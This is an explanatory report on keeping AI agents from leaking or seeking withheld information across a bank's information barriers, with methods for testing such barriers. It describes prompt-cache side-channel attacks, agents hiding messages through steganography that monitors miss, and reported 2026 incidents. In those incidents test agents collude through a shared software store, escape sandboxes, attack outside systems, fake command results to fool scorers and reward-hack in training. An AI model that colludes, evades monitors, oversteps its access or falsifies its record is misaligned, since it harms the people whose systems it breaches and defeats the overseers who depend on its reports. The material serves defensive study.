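Fahey tested only one model per provider, and the paper's suggestion that outsiders could then reconstruct whole prompts relies on work by Gu and colleagues, who had tried to do so and failed. The finding about credentials matters more for a bank, because if it sends every department's requests through one internal gateway with a single credential, the provider can't tell the merger team's requests from the trading desk's.

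### Memory shared on one server

A bank that runs a model on its own server can have the same problem in a worse form. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, can keep the stored numbers in the graphics processor's memory and reuse them for any matching request. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the shared cache looks up entries by text alone, without checking which customer sent the request.

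Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found that the order of replies is a clearer signal than their speed. When several requests are waiting, SGLang first serves the one whose opening has the longest match in memory. An ordinary user can therefore send several guesses and learn from the order of the replies which one matched somebody else's prompt. The researchers used a second language model to propose likely guesses and reconstructed other users' prompts token by token.

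They recovered all or part of the prompt in 95% of cases with no background knowledge, and in 99% when they knew the template and needed only the user's entries. In one example, they found out a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 requests. Both rates include partial recoveries. Without background knowledge, the method recovered 81% of the text on average.

Wu and colleagues ran these tests on one graphics processor with Llama 2 13B, now an old model. The attack worked less well with more than 200 simultaneous users, because their requests pushed older entries out of memory. They didn't try it on a public cloud, where an observer's request may go to a different machine from the target's. Unusual words were hard to guess. In one prompt, guessing the first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 requests when the researchers had no background knowledge. An obscure project name would therefore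 give some protection.

The attack is efficient because the observer can confirm each token separately. Suppose a secret consists of three tokens, each with 1,000 possible values. Guessing all three at once could take up to a billion attempts, but checking them one by one takes at most 3,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that the server ignore small differences in match length when deciding whom to serve first, which would force an observer to guess several tokens together. They also recommend limiting how many requests each user can send.

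Separate caches would eliminate the signal, but the server would need more memory and would have to repeat computations that users could have shared. To avoid that overhead, *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing the harmless parts of prompts and isolating the sensitive ones. But someone has to identify the sensitive parts, and the office tests of oversharing suggest that software would often miss a sentence about a takeover. A bank that already uses a separate agent for each client would do better to give each client a separate cache too.

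The model and the search index are shared, as well as the cache. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that every request carry a token identifying the customer, and that all three check it before returning anything. Inside a bank, the token would have to identify both the client and the department.

### Hidden messages in ordinary text

Separate caches and fixed reply times do not stop an agent from deliberately hiding a secret in a message it is allowed to send. Hiding a message in innocent-looking content is called steganography. In a simple scheme, the first letters of successive sentences spell a word. Other schemes use word lengths or the choice between synonyms. The sender and receiver need to agree on the scheme or be able to guess it.

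*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With another model watching, GPT-4 agents passed a hidden message undetected about 26% of the time. In a case study, the researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, told it to keep this secret, and had a user ask for investment advice. GPT-4 refused until the researchers gave it some knowledge that it shared with the user and assumed the overseer lacked. It then passed on the advice in disguised form.

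Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not carry out advanced steganography, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. GPT-4 could not encrypt a message unaided, but could with a tool for running code.

More recent models are much better at the simple schemes. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models by giving them ordinary requests, such as one for travel advice, together with a short message to hide and a rule for encoding it. Each model wrote 2,400 texts and then tried to decode them. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the message from 89% of its texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 59% and GPT-5.4 mini from 53%.

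The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so these figures measure ability, not willingness. They may also somewhat overstate that ability. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases. It seems to have filled in a plausible phrase instead of reading every letter.

A more worrying finding is that the hidden messages were hard to detect. The researchers wrote a program to check whether each text contained its message, and gave it every message in advance, an advantage a bank's filter would not have. At first the program missed hundreds of Gemini's texts, because Gemini had encoded the messages in ways the rules didn't cover, such as odd and even word lengths. Even after the researchers added these patterns, the program couldn't explain 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries across the three models.

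Another language model may not do better as a monitor. Of 158 texts that hid messages in word lengths, Gemini decoded 157, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one, though all three had the encoding rule. Explaining how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 on a mixed set of 72 texts. A monitor's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the monitor doesn't know what pattern to look for.

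Some schemes leave no pattern to find, because a sender and receiver who share a secret key and control how the model chooses its words can make text carrying a hidden message statistically identical to ordinary output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, and describes a shift towards methods with provable security. These counts don't show which side is ahead, but they suggest that a bank shouldn't rely on detection alone.

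The bank can disrupt many schemes without detecting them by having a separate model paraphrase each message before it goes out. This changes first letters, word lengths and the choice of synonyms. Paraphrasing delays messages and may alter their meaning, which would matter in a contract. Motwani and colleagues proved that it can't remove every hidden message, because the agent still chooses what to say.

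Suppose eight restaurants are equally suitable for a lunch. The agent's recommendation can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however the paraphraser words it. Seven such recommendations can carry 21 bits, enough to identify one price among a million. The bank could remove this channel by picking the restaurant at random, but it can't do that for choices where it needs the agent's judgment.

### How fast a weak signal can leak a secret

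Lampson pointed out that a noisy covert channel still works with a suitable code. Information theory gives the highest rate at which it can work, called the channel's capacity. Take a channel that carries one binary signal a second, such as a fast or slow reply, and suppose that noise flips each signal with probability p. Its capacity in bits per second is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

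H(p) measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether a given signal is wrong. With 10% errors, H(0.1) is about 0.47, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits a second. A 256-bit key, the usual size for strong encryption, would take 256 / 0.53 seconds, or about eight minutes. The same calculation for other channels and secrets gives these minimum times:

| Channel | Price among a million (20 bits) | Key (256 bits) | 3,000-character memo (24,000 bits) | Archive (1 gigabyte) |
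|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal a second, 10% errors | 38 seconds | 8 minutes | 13 hours | 480 years |
| One signal a second, 30% errors | 3 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.3 days | 2,100 years |
| One signal a second, 45% errors | 46 minutes | 10 hours | 38 days | 35,000 years |
| One signal a minute, 10% errors | 38 minutes | 8 hours | 31 days | 29,000 years |

A bank can therefore stop its archive from leaking through such a channel with very little effort, but the price of a bid can leak through any channel in the table in under an hour. A limit on the total volume of outgoing data would also catch the archive but miss the price.

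The times assume a sender and receiver who cooperate and use an ideal code. Real codes are slower, particularly for short messages. A side channel has no cooperating sender, so it usually leaks less than its capacity, and the observer may have no use for what it leaks. A crude code is still enough for a very small secret. If the sender repeats one bit five times, each copy has a 10% chance of being received wrongly, and the receiver takes the majority, the result is wrong less than 1% of the time.

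The table also shows what the usual defences achieve. Random delays add errors, which lower the channel's capacity. The capacity reaches zero only at an error rate of exactly 50%, when the signal is random. Near that point, halving the gap between the error rate and 50% makes a leak take four times as long. More noise gives the bank more time, but it also affects legitimate users.

Releasing messages only once a minute reduces the number of signals an agent can send. Padding every reply to the same size prevents it from signalling through size, but it can still signal by replying or staying silent. If it may send one fixed-size message an hour, that choice alone can carry up to one bit an hour, or a 20-bit price in 20 hours. To close this channel, the system would have to send a message every hour, using dummy text that an observer can't tell from a real message whenever the agent sends nothing.

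Slowing a channel protects a secret only if the secret loses its value before it gets through. Replacing an encryption key every hour would defeat a channel that needs eight hours to leak one. But a bank can't change the fact that it is advising on a takeover, which is a single bit, and sending that bit repeatedly would get it through the slowest channels in the table in about ten minutes. To protect a secret this small, the bank has to keep traders from observing the results or timing of any work done by an agent that knows about the deal.

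## When agents seek out information withheld from them

Suppose a trader asks an agent whether a company is likely to receive a takeover bid this month. The answer is in the merger team's files, which the bank's information barrier keeps the agent from reading. The agent would do its job better if it got past the barrier, so its ordinary efforts to find a good answer can turn into a search for a way around it. An agent that overshares in an email usually has no such incentive, because leaking doesn't help it do its job.

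A barrier is harder to build when agents actively look for the information it withholds. Against careless agents, it mainly has to close the routes that normal work is likely to use. An agent that is searching may try routes nobody has thought of, and it loses little if an attempt fails.

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

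### Three barriers around one test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It intended three barriers to contain them:

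- Between runs: each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no approved way to contact the others.
- Between the agents and the internet: the sandboxes had no direct connection.
- Between the agents and the answers: each agent had to earn its flag by exploiting the weakness named in the task.

The agents still had to install software, which OpenAI let them do from an internal package store that could itself download from the internet. Many runs logged in to the store with the same credential, much as Virtu's staff shared passwords to its customer database. Every sandbox could therefore reach the same internet-connected system.

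### Notes in the software store

The barrier between runs failed first, during training in May. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes, and over time they turned the store into a message board, or in Lampson's terms, a storage channel. The shared credential let them write files as well as read them, so they didn't have to break into anything.

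The internet barrier had failed by 26 May. Agents used a flaw in the store to make it contact outside websites for them, and they learned to do this partly from the message board.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The runs continued |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
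| 5 July | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the store without the shared credential and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the store's credentials | Staff stopped the tests and began tracing what the agents had done |

The people who received the June alert correctly identified the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the crash as a security fault, fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the store erased the board, but only as a side effect.

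### The intrusion and the shutdown

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, through a different weakness in the store. They also rebuilt the message board, this time putting messages in folder names. According to METR, more than 50 agents found it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 servers, obtain further credentials and download four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

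Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alert three days later was about the agents' attempts to take over OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when credentials they found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. That day they disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

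Losing the barrier between runs made every other barrier weaker. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way to the internet by itself. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the runs are properly separated, only one or two agents are likely to get out, but if the agents share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the other 1,199 how. METR also found agents running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do.

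Messages from other agents also weakened the agents' restraint. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But METR counted 533 agents as active on the board in the hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in.

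### Why the agents kept looking

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR notes that some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness named in the task doesn't allow a working attack. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one.

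This is strong evidence of a link, but it does not establish that impossibility itself caused agents to cross the barrier. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working after others have finished, so it has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they used more reasoning effort, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning effort than its products do. A tester could separate the two causes by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks while holding the amount of reasoning fixed.

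Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. It took control of its own machine and changed the time from there.

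OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. As the run went on, agents tried more often to probe systems outside the task. They sent each other unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from legitimate training in which agents collaborate through an official tool.

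The main model had also trained while the first message board was in use. Erasing the board removed the notes but not anything the model's weights had retained from that training. The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because METR agreed not to examine it.

OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, largely from public information about the test, so the barrier around the answers had failed before the attack on Hugging Face began. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would show them how to pass that check. OpenAI wasn't running the check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

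METR's account is more persuasive because it draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and OpenAI's shorter account describes the same concern with the scorer. However, METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI models that it describes as often unreliable. If METR is right, a list of secrets to protect should include anything that affects how an agent's work will be judged. For example, a bank might protect its deal files but overlook the spreadsheet in which managers score the agent's forecasts.

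The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked a command's result or disguised the command itself. All the cases it saw were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Even if OpenAI is right, the attempts are another reason to keep logs outside an agent's control.

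### Would ordinary instructions have stopped it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. The company compared the plain instructions used in research with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the commercial setup could reduce such attacks to less than 1% of their previous rate.

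A reduction that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the experiment was of reasonable size, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the starting rate. Its wording, "can drop", may also describe the best result rather than the average. The comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much the instructions alone achieved. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested, which may not be the main model from the incident because OpenAI had shut that one down by 25 July.

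Even the full reduction might not have been enough. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to ten, and any of those ten could post its method on a shared message board. The written privacy rules that Shim and colleagues tested also worked well until someone devised a new kind of attack. Good instructions are worth having because they take little effort to write, but a barrier should still hold when an agent ignores them.

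OpenAI also tested its monitors on records of the incident. These monitors are separate models that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI had not been running them on the tests where the incident occurred. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do better on this case than on an unfamiliar one. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and the June alert did not change what people did.

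### Claude without the barrier

Anthropic's models behaved in related ways when a barrier was missing. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected. Claude broke into real systems while looking for a flag that was supposed to be inside the test. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

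In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository where most Python programmers get their software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

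Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to influence. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It continued much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident as closely, but the incident suggests, as the unsolved ExploitGym tasks do, that an agent needs an acceptable way to stop.

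No model had to defeat a barrier in these four incidents, so they are evidence of what models do with access, not of how well isolation works. The mistaken instructions may have made things worse, because an agent that has been told it is offline has a reason to dismiss signs that it is online. A bank should therefore check that a barrier exists before telling an agent that it does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access when it ran Mythos 5 on a similar exercise. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

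Smaller cases are closer to what a bank might encounter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but an agent that works around a paywall could also work around the restrictions on a locked deal folder.

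### What the companies changed

Both companies have cut off internet access where they can. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic ended live web access in its internal evaluations in October. Later that month, OpenAI did the same when training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). This removes a route to withheld information instead of policing its use, but it also prevents models from practising on live websites.

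OpenAI also removed the software store from its research sandboxes and added separate network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the wider group of machines. If each layer fails in 1% of attempts, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together in 0.01%. But barriers that depend on one shared system can fail together, however many there are. In July, the agents used the software store to get past both the barrier between runs and the barrier to the internet.

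In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Monitors now automatically stop a training job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

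A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because staff decided not to stop the test. A change to the rules for responding to alerts may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the activity continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

OpenAI is also changing its training rewards so that graders give credit to a model that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. This addresses the link between being given an impossible task and crossing a barrier more directly than network controls do, but OpenAI has not yet shown how well it works on the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

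### A security failure or a weakening defence?

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. OpenAI gave thousands of agents a shared credential and a shared place to write, ran the tests without its usual monitors, and continued them after its staff found the message board. Pausing the tests on 27 June until someone had dealt with the board would probably have prevented the attack. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

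Model behaviour can also improve. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weaker evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

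The other reading is that isolation becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws. The July agents used several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI could not have fixed in advance by installing updates. After OpenAI repaired the store, agents were back online within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes gaps in its later design too. When OpenAI set its own models to attack the new defences, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company to find such gaps itself, but if checking a defence takes the strongest available model, the company will have to check it again when a stronger model arrives.

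Neither company has published how often successive models get past the same barrier, a comparison that would settle the question. The agents in July differed from ordinary ones in ability, but also in training, the amount of reasoning they could do and their contact with one another. Nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed.

The first reading explains July better, because several ordinary precautions could have broken the chain, but the second is the safer basis for building a barrier. A barrier that relies on its software having no undiscovered flaws will weaken as models get better at finding them, whereas models can't exploit a connection that doesn't exist. To handle the trader's question about a takeover, the bank should run the agent on systems with no route to the deal files, not even through a shared software store. It should also accept "public information doesn't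 show whether a bid is coming" as a complete answer.

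## Testing a barrier before relying on it

Suppose the bank has built that agent, with no intended route to the deal files, and someone has to decide whether to approve it for the trading desk. Watching the agent fail to answer a trader's question about a takeover helps little, because that tests only one question on one path. The approver needs a test that would probably find a leak if there were one, and an estimate of how much leaking the test could miss.

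### Mapping what both sides share

The approver starts by listing every system that both the merger team's agents and the traders' agents use, such as the model account, prompt cache, search index, memory store, calendars and logs. The approver then lists everyone above the barrier, including executives, risk managers and any agent that sets limits or priorities for both sides. Both lists should cover permissions that agents hold but never use. As Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent can complete a normal run without using its excessive access, so records of past runs won't reveal it.

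A tester who checks only the agents' final answers will miss many leaks. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran agents on 1,000 invented tasks and looked for sensitive data that the task didn't require. When agents worked in teams, such data appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of exchanges between agents. They conclude that checking only outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere, so an output check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. These rates won't hold for other systems, because the models date from 2024 and some of the messages passed between agents that a bank would put on the same side of a barrier.

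Shared memory needs its own check. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve several users at once. When they gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol a shared memory as well as private ones, the agents put less inappropriate information in their messages to each other, so a tester who read only those messages would have recorded an improvement. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

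### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique planted string that shows information has crossed a barrier if it turns up elsewhere. The bank can use details of invented takeovers of invented companies, since a real company's name might tempt somebody to make a real trade. Each location on the merger team's side gets its own project name and odd price, such as $47.13, so that a hit shows where the leak began. A program then searches for the canaries, and simple encodings of them, in the traders' answers, the logs, the memory store, the search index and other agents' files.

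*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing with fake names and record numbers in realistic formats. Testers should try to extract them directly and indirectly, for example by asking for a summary or a list.

A badly chosen canary can make a leaky barrier appear to work. In one of the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the agent shared only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but should have played no part in it. An agent is unlikely to reveal a random code placed in a deal file. A signing date is a better canary because a helpful agent might well mention it to a trader who asks about unusual trading volume.

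*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also checks whether the canary is in the model's context before the model writes anything. If a trader's agent has the canary in its context, the barrier has already failed, even if the reply doesn't mention it. Alpay and Alpay add that although finding a canary proves a leak, a test that finds none doesn't prove safety. An agent could leak information without repeating the canary, for example by writing "Something big is coming next Wednesday."

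Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a search can miss. They trained open models to memorize made-up secrets and then, in most cases, to refuse various requests for them. They tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on each of 48 pairings of a secret and a model, and 30 pairings leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who tried 256 prompts at random would, on average, have found nothing in 41% of those 30, because many leaked on only a handful of prompts. Focusing the search on prompts like those that had already worked found more leaks in the same pairings, but missed about as many pairings entirely, because the tester has no successful prompts to guide the search until the first leak turns up.

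### Running matched pairs

Canary searches also miss leaks that don't put the secret in writing, such as through a quicker reply, a room booking or a refusal. To catch these, the tester runs the same trader's task twice, once when the merger team has a live deal and once when it doesn't, and keeps everything else the same. An observer who sees only what a trader could see then tries to identify which run had the deal.

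The formal ideal is noninterference, in which the secret makes no observable difference. Let V(x, s) be everything the observer sees when the ordinary inputs are x and the secret is s. Agents behave partly at random, so the definition compares probabilities. For every x, every two secrets s and s′, and every set O of possible observations,

Pr[V(x, s) is in O] = Pr[V(x, s′) is in O]

A single run can't show whether noninterference holds, because the condition concerns the difference between runs. If it holds, the observer will be right half the time, whatever method they use. Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore shows a departure from noninterference, but gives only a minimum estimate of its size, since a better observer might score higher. Membership tests on training data use similar logic. A good observer is a classifier trained on some pairs and tested on new ones, with an experienced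 trader as a second opinion.

Suppose the observer is right in 118 of 200 pairs, or 59%. An observer who was only guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, so information is leaking. If the observer is right in 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 43% to 57%, so a small leak could remain.

Useful agents often break noninterference by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability, so its replies have to depend on a private calendar. The paper compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys instructions hidden in outside text. Only leaks that the reference version lacks count against the agent. This test works for prompt injection, but a bank's agent would pass it even if its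 ordinary plan included oversharing. A bank should instead list the permitted differences in advance, such as a published change to the restricted list, and count every other difference as a leak.

The result also depends on what the observer can see. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and a hidden instruction is meant to get private data sent in its place. An observer who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who also sees when they arrive can learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, because the reply goes out one step early if the two match. The tester should therefore give the observer the timings as well as the text.

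Irrelevant differences between runs can mislead the observer. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran seven agents on 400 security test cases and changed only a random seed in the test program. Up to 17% of an agent's results changed, because the seed altered the order in which the agent saw its tools. If the tester puts every run with a deal on one server and every run without one on another, the observer may just learn to tell the servers apart. The tester should assign servers and seeds at random, and include some pairs in which the secret doesn't differ. The observer should do no better than chance on those pairs.

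### Leaving a path open on purpose

A test may find no path through a barrier because the test itself is poor. To check, the tester deliberately opens a path in a copy of the system and sees whether the test detects it, which is called a positive control. The study of the shekel market had an equivalent, since its method detected information sharing between funds with no barrier between them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a drug trial reports no side effects.

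The bank needs to check its test with two deliberate leaks, one obvious and one subtle. For the obvious leak, it can let a trader's agent read one deal folder. For the subtle one, it can have the merger team's agent book a room on a calendar that traders can see. If the test detects the folder access but misses the booking, a clean result is not evidence that there are no subtle leaks.

Positive controls also show whether the tester has done enough runs. Bounite and Iklassov added a small effect of three percentage points to their own data. Averaging over six tool orders on each side of the comparison detected it in all 2,000 simulated repeats. For one agent, comparing single runs detected it only 29.5% of the time.

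### What 300 clean runs prove

If each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%. At 10,000 runs a day, that still allows about 100 leaks a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Leaks still possible at 10,000 runs a day |
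|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.000027% | 1 a year |

These figures assume that the test catches every leak. If the positive controls show that it catches only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). With 80% detection, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.25%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the same point in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, writing that "zero is not a rate". They also offer a shortcut for estimating failure rates in models that fine-tuning has made safer. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, going further and further until the failure is common enough to measure, and then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate failure rates as low as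 one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

The method requires the model's complete word probabilities from before and after fine-tuning, which a bank that buys a commercial model is unlikely to have. It also measures only the model's own failures, so it wouldn't find a cache that leaks information. Few banks will do 11 million test runs, so removing a connection will usually work better than trying to show that agents rarely misuse it.

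### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 repeats of ten tasks, and each task turns out the same way every time, the tester has only ten independent results, and the bound is 26%. Repeats can add no new information, as when Feng and Stiller reran all their single-prompt checks in the same order and every output was identical.

Stopping as soon as the results look good also invalidates the bound. With a true leak rate of 1%, a batch of 300 runs has a 5% chance of being clean. A tester who keeps starting new batches after ineffective fixes has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. It limits the chance that the next run will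 reveal a new kind of failure. This helps the tester decide when to stop exploring, but a system could meet the limit while leaking every day in a way the tester already knows about.

The basic method of Li, Hays and colleagues and the simple bound both assume that test tasks are drawn at random from real use. Suppose that 5% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the test, and that the agent leaks in a fifth of them. The test can find no leaks even though the agent leaks about 100 times in 10,000 real runs. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if the tester knows what the difference is.

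Leak rates from random tests don't measure the risk from an attacker, who chooses tasks deliberately and needs only one prompt that leaks. Thirteen of Feng and Stiller's 30 leaking pairings leaked on seven or fewer of 4,096 prompts, which a random test would usually miss. The written privacy rules that Shim and colleagues tested held up well against the attacks they were built to resist, but not against new ones. The bank should have people attack the barrier in a separate test, let them change tactics as they learn, and record how long they tried.

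### What published benchmarks measure

A vendor may offer a score on a published privacy benchmark as evidence, but each benchmark covers only part of the problem. The table below lists CIMemories, from 2025, and four benchmarks from 2026. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrivacyBench, which follows an agent through 986 sequences of four to eight tasks while new emails and appointments arrive.

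| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | One user's facts appearing in the wrong task | Tools and other users |
| CI-Work | Oversharing while doing office tasks | Build-up over several tasks, and leaks between users |
| AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues | Outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory | Large-scale results for tools, logs and saved files |
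| PiSAs, by Gupta and colleagues | Facts reaching the wrong user of a shared system | Attackers, and leaks from one task into a later one |
| PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues | Outgoing leaks over a sequence of tasks | Attackers in the main results, and several users sharing one agent |

The sequences matter because small failure rates add up. Across six models, agents completed 68–90% of single steps in PrivacyBench without a leak, but only 13–53% of whole sequences. The whole-sequence rates are close to what independent failures would produce over six steps. Adding a privacy reminder to the instructions changed the single-step rate by at most 3.2 percentage points.

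Among other recent benchmarks, one by Guo and colleagues covers leaks that emerge over many tool calls in different applications, and *Loose Lips* (2026) covers long conversations between agents with persistent memory. None of the five in the table measures what an observer could learn from timing or a shared cache, or tests whether an agent would quietly trade on a secret. They also test somebody else's set-up, so the bank can use a good score to shortlist a model but still has to test its own barrier.

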